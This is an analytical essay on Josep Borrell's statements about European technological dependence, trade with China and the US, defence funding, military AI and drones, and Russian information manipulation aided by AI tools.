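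The EU has taken up both ideas. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, and a month later it published a strategy for the Savings and Investments Union. The sums are still modest beside American ones. The companies behind Stargate, a single data-centre project, plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on NVIDIA chips, so Borrell's first remedy gives European researchers more computing capacity but doesn't make them independent of American technology.

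### The "adjustment variable"

His third lesson from California was about Chinese exports. During his visit, the Biden administration announced 100% tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Borrell feared that China would send to Europe what it could no longer sell in America. He told the Stanford students that Europe could not be the "adjustment variable" of the Chinese economy, meaning the part that has to change so the rest can stay the same.

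Borrell attributed China's surplus to heavy subsidies and weak demand at home. In his EEAS post on the visit, he cited an estimate by the Kiel Institute for the World Economy that China's industrial subsidies were three to nine times as high as those of major OECD countries. Chinese households consume too little to absorb what the factories produce, so the rest goes abroad. He wrote that Europe would have to protect its industries if China did not change. He mistakenly described the EU's cases on electric cars and wind turbines as anti-dumping procedures. The car case was about subsidies, and the turbine inquiry already used the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which he listed among the tools Europe might use later. In October 2024 the EU added duties of up to 35.3% on Chinese electric cars.

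American friends had told Borrell that Europe should simply subsidise its industry as the United States did. He replied that the EU has no federal treasury to pay for this. If each government subsidised its own companies, the richest would outspend the others and break up the single market. He asked the United States and the EU to coordinate, since otherwise each would bear part of the cost of the other's protectionism.

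That coordination did not happen, and in July 2025 the EU accepted an American tariff of 15% on most of its exports. China sold less to the United States that year and more to Europe, and its worldwide trade surplus passed $1 trillion for the first time, much as Borrell had feared.

### Who pays for Europe to catch up?

Mario Draghi's report of September 2024 estimated that Europe needed an extra €750–800 billion a year in public and private investment to catch up, or 4.4–4.7% of the EU's GDP. Borrell gave the figures as around €800 billion and 5%. He agreed with the diagnosis but thought the target "very difficult to achieve". He thought private investors would come in only if governments put up enough money first. That required larger national contributions, new EU revenues or joint debt, and Germany and others had already rejected joint debt.

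Borrell also argued, as most of the debate about the report had not, that if governments wanted the investment but would not agree on new money, they might take it from what Europe spends abroad. Poorer countries would then lose help with climate change and debt just as Europe was closing its markets to protect its industries. Borrell thought that the EU had been too open in the past and might now let "the pendulum swing too far". He said Europe could lose partners around the Mediterranean and in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, and South and South-East Asia.

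This would be bad for technology policy too, because reducing dependence on China means buying raw materials from some of these same countries. Borrell warned against an "extractivist" approach, in which Europe ships out the ore and the profitable processing is done elsewhere. He wanted to help the producing countries build industries of their own. His reasoning is sound, but he was asking the EU to find money for its partners on top of €800 billion a year at home, which he had already explained it would struggle to raise.

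### Relying less on the United States

Borrell had long hinted that depending on an ally could also be a problem. In April 2023 he told Parliament that when one side of an alliance is much stronger, the alliance becomes "something else whose name I will not pronounce here". At Stanford a year later, he still thanked the Americans for the liquefied gas that had helped Europe replace Russian supplies.

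Borrell was blunter at a business gathering in the Catalan Pyrenees on 11 June 2026. Brussels Signal's *Borrell warns war is ‘a possible reality’ in Europe* reports that he urged the EU to rely less on the United States, particularly in technology and energy. He said Europe should develop its own capabilities rather than return to Russian gas or move closer to China, and he cited China's fifty-year rise as proof that doing so takes resources and clear goals.

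The EU had told Washington nearly the reverse in August 2025, when it said in a joint statement on trade that it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028 and at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.

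## How did he describe AI in war and in information manipulation?

Borrell extended his worry about foreign suppliers to weapons in *Defence technologies – Time to Think Big Again*, which the EEAS published in October 2024. He spends most of the post arguing that Europe should spend more on defence and do so jointly, and he presents AI as one of the things it has to pay for.

### Civilian technology at the front

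Borrell begins with inventions that passed from military to civilian use. Britain developed radar in 1935, and he credits American military programmes of the 1960s and 1970s with the internet, computer chips and GPS. Chips are a poor example because engineers at two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the integrated circuit in the late 1950s, and the armed forces and the space programme then became its first large customers. An army can speed up a technology by buying it early, which supports Borrell's case for joint purchasing more than his case for military research.

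He argues that technology now often moves from civilian to military use. An advanced chip costs billions to develop, and only large civilian markets, from computer games to AI, can recoup that. His other examples come from Ukraine. Microsoft protected the country's computer networks from the cyberattack that opened the invasion, the satellite service Starlink kept the army connected when Russia attacked the internet infrastructure, and Ukrainian soldiers now use drones modelled on commercial ones against tanks. He had touched on this a year earlier in the EEAS's *Lessons from the war in Ukraine for the future of EU defence*, where he praised the Ukrainians for using older weapons and commercial technology well.

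An army that relies on a company is exposed to its owner's decisions. In September 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, refused a Ukrainian request to extend the service to Crimea for a naval drone attack. Borrell doesn't mention this, although he understood the problem. In an August 2024 post on the EU Satellite Centre, which analyses satellite images for governments, he noted that more than 90% of the centre's data came from commercial operators. He warned that in a crisis they might serve whoever paid most or sell exclusive rights to the images.

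The only company Borrell names as a dangerous dependence is DJI, the Chinese firm that makes an estimated 70% of the world's commercial drones. He objects both to relying on so few suppliers and to their not being "strategically aligned" with Europe. He rules out self-sufficiency and wants more partnerships with trusted countries. Ukraine looked like a promising partner, since he counted more than 200 drone factories there and had visited one that February. But many Ukrainian manufacturers bought their motors, batteries and electronics from China, the kind of indirect dependence he had warned about in trade.

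### What does the AI do?

Borrell writes that militaries already use AI in autonomous weapons, cyber operations and surveillance. He says it helps drones in Ukraine avoid obstacles and identify possible targets. He adds that it can combine data from sensors on robots and drones to map the battlefield and predict where an attack will come.

Borrell doesn't explain why a piloted drone needs AI, but the main reason is jamming. Most small drones depend on a radio link, and if the enemy cuts it in the last few hundred metres, the drone usually misses. Software that can recognise a tank and steer towards it makes the link unnecessary over that distance. But the pilot can then no longer call off the attack, so a modest technical improvement makes the weapon somewhat more autonomous.

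In the rest of the passage, Borrell writes about robots in general and predicts that ground robots "will do everything, from reconnaissance to direct attacks". He reports that Russia had already deployed unmanned vehicles that fire anti-tank missiles, while Ukraine used robots to evacuate the wounded. Sea drones had helped reopen the Black Sea. A swarm of aerial drones costing €500 each could stop a battle tank, and even an F-35 fighter jet would struggle against them. NATO had some experience of this in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Dutch F-35s helped shoot down a few of them, with missiles that cost far more than the drones.

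Borrell writes that a modern soldier relies "a staggering 80%" on space services, but he gives no source, and it is unclear what the percentage measures. His statement that autonomous weapons already use AI also needs qualification. Two years later, activists said that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in only a few cases, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

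Borrell's best example of the EU itself using AI for security was its Satellite Centre. Demand for the centre's work had more than doubled since he took office, and it delivered almost 80% of its products within a day. He attributed this to AI tools the centre had developed to help its analysts, who still interpreted the images.

### Who decides to fire?

Borrell mentioned autonomous weapons in the October post but didn't discuss whether a human should approve an attack or what the law allows. He also didn't raise these questions in his keynote speech to a defence conference four days later, or in his 2023 posts on the lessons of Ukraine and on the European Defence Agency. His predecessor, Federica Mogherini, had treated the issue as part of her role. In September 2018 she set out the EU's position that humans must make the decisions on lethal force, according to the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons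 must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*.

The EU kept to this position under Borrell. A month after his post, it told a meeting in Geneva that humans must keep appropriate control over lethal autonomous weapons and remain accountable for the use of force (European Union, *CCW Conference 2024*, 2024). It also supported a "two-tier" approach, under which governments would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the others.

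Borrell was writing to get money for defence, and discussing limits would not have helped him. The omission is still surprising, because he had warned that technical and legal definitions are political, and the Geneva talks are about such definitions. In the *EU Statement* (2025), delivered in New York, EU diplomats said they expected concrete results by the end of 2026. That November the governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome. The talks proceed by consensus, so one government can block them.

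### Too little money, spent separately

Borrell says the United States spends ten times as much on military research and development as the EU and its member states, €130 billion a year against €14.4 billion. Those figures make it nine times as much, but the European Defence Agency later put actual European spending for 2024 at €13 billion, which would make him right. The gap is much narrower in defence investment as a whole, which includes buying equipment. In March 2024 Borrell said that member states had invested €58 billion in 2022 and the Pentagon $215 billion, less than four times as much.

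Borrell thinks Europe makes the shortage worse by dividing the money among national programmes. Governments buy only 18% of their equipment together, about half the 35% target they set in 2007. Small national orders keep companies small, and small companies cannot afford much research. He also asks governments not to overuse Article 346, a treaty provision that lets them bypass EU procurement rules on grounds of national security.

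His main example of pooled research is the European Defence Fund, which pays for projects such as a radar led by the Italian company Leonardo. Its budget is €8 billion over seven years, or about €1.1 billion a year. That is 8% of Europe's military research spending and less than 1% of America's. A separate scheme for small companies had awarded €225 million to about 400 of them that year, roughly €560,000 each. These sums are enough to get companies from different countries to work together, but too small to close the gap he describes.

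The October post added a description of how technology was changing war to an argument Borrell had been making for years. In *Powering up European defence*, written after the European Defence Agency's annual conference in late 2023, he had complained about the fragmented industry, the lack of joint purchasing and falling spending on research and technology. He wrote that "invest better, together", a phrase he had used since the start of his term, had to stop being a slogan. He also recalled a banker telling him that the bank's risk committee would advise against financing defence projects. The 2023 post does not discuss AI, drones or joint debt. By March 2024 Borrell was calling for all three, though he gave AI and drones only a sentence.

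He had also warned about foreign purchases, saying that almost 80% of additional equipment since the invasion of Ukraine had come from outside the EU. That figure seems too high for the whole period. It comes from a French think tank's count of orders in the first year of the war. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London later found that European NATO members had spent about half their money on European systems.

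### Borrowing for defence

Borrell thought Europe could not wait for the next long-term EU budget, which begins in 2028. He wanted the European Investment Bank to finance more defence projects and the EU to issue joint debt, as it had during the pandemic. If governments truly saw Russia as an existential threat, he wrote, they would make that choice quickly.

In *Defence*, the keynote speech of 16 October, Borrell (2024) explained what the debt could pay for. He was most confident about military aid to Ukraine, because he believed that only a stronger Ukrainian army would bring Putin to negotiate. He found it harder to justify buying equipment for EU armies. Some governments spent 4% of GDP on their forces and others 1.8%, and he asked why those that had already paid should now pay for the "laggards". The EU could also borrow to expand arms factories, but might waste a lot of money if the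 armies did not need what the factories produced.

In the October post, Borrell wrote that borrowing for Ukraine would "certainly" be in accordance with the treaty. The law is less clear, because the EU treaty forbids using the EU budget for operations with military or defence implications. This is why the fund he used to arm Ukraine sat outside the budget.

Governments have since done much of what he wanted. In May 2025 they created SAFE, through which the EU borrows up to €150 billion and lends it to member states, mostly for joint defence purchases. At least 65% of the components by value must come from the EU, Ukraine or a few associated European countries. Each government repays its own loan, which largely answers the objection about laggards but also means that a heavily indebted country gets cheaper credit and no real help with the cost. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow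 another €90 billion for Ukraine. The European Investment Bank widened its defence lending in 2025, although it still doesn't finance weapons or ammunition.

The European Defence Agency expected military research spending to reach €17 billion in 2025, a large increase on the year before but only about an eighth of the American figure Borrell had used. He remained at least as worried about war after leaving office. In June 2026 he called it "a possible reality" on the EU's borders, Brussels Signal reported.

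### The "industry of lies"

Borrell also regarded propaganda as a weapon. In February 2023 he wrote that Putin had built an "industry of lies" to make people doubt everything and to shift the blame for the war, with Africa among its main targets. The EU calls this foreign information manipulation and interference. Unlike "disinformation", the term also covers fake accounts and other deceptive methods, even when the message is true. Borrell proposed a centre where governments and civil society groups could share what they knew about such campaigns, and he wanted the EU to be more active in local languages. He did not mention AI in the post, though ChatGPT had been released ten weeks earlier.

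In a speech to an EEAS conference in January 2024, Borrell said that AI was revolutionising the manipulation of content because it had made false material much cheaper to produce and much harder to detect. He thought this gave attackers a further advantage in a year when about sixty elections were due around the world.

The cases he described are evidence of organised Russian interference, but they did not depend on AI and show little about how much AI adds to it. In October 2023, people sprayed 250 blue Stars of David on buildings in Paris. Some commentators blamed Muslims, while more than 1,000 automated accounts spread pictures of the stars in over 2,500 posts. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, traced the online campaign to a Russian network and warned other EU countries. In Spain, two days before the 2023 election, someone copied the website of Madrid's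 regional government and published a false warning that the disbanded terrorist group ETA would attack polling stations. Both operations needed local knowledge and good timing.

Borrell was more specific in a post on 3 June 2024, days before the European elections. He wrote that better machine translation allowed propagandists to produce more material in more languages, and that pro-Kremlin outlets worked in over twenty. He also described "doppelganger" sites, which imitate real newspapers. OpenAI had published supporting evidence on 30 May, reporting that five covert campaigns, including the Russian one known as Doppelganger, had used its models to translate texts and write comments. It found no sign that this had won them a meaningfully larger audience.

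Most of his remedies predated the new tools. He wanted faster detection, sanctions, training for journalists, and use of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of online platforms. In the January speech he also recommended sometimes ignoring a false story, because denying it can spread it further. He rejected any "ministry of truth", pointing out that authoritarian governments use disinformation laws against dissidents. In June he asked readers to check their "information diet" as they would their food. He did not mention that the AI Act, which governments had approved two weeks earlier, requires labels on deepfakes.

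Later campaigns support his point about cost. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, used widely available AI tools to make fake images and clone voices. Researchers at Reset Tech and Check First counted 230 pieces of its content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the nine months to May 2025. Propagandists may also be using AI to fill the web with articles for chatbots to repeat, which Borrell did not discuss. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network called Pravda in a third of its tests. A later academic study found a rate of about 5%.

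Borrell had counted on American help, and in January 2024 he said the EU and the United States had agreed on common methods for describing information manipulation campaigns. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, which the Trump administration accused of censoring Americans. That November the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU institutions and governments would share information about such threats, much as Borrell had suggested in 2023.
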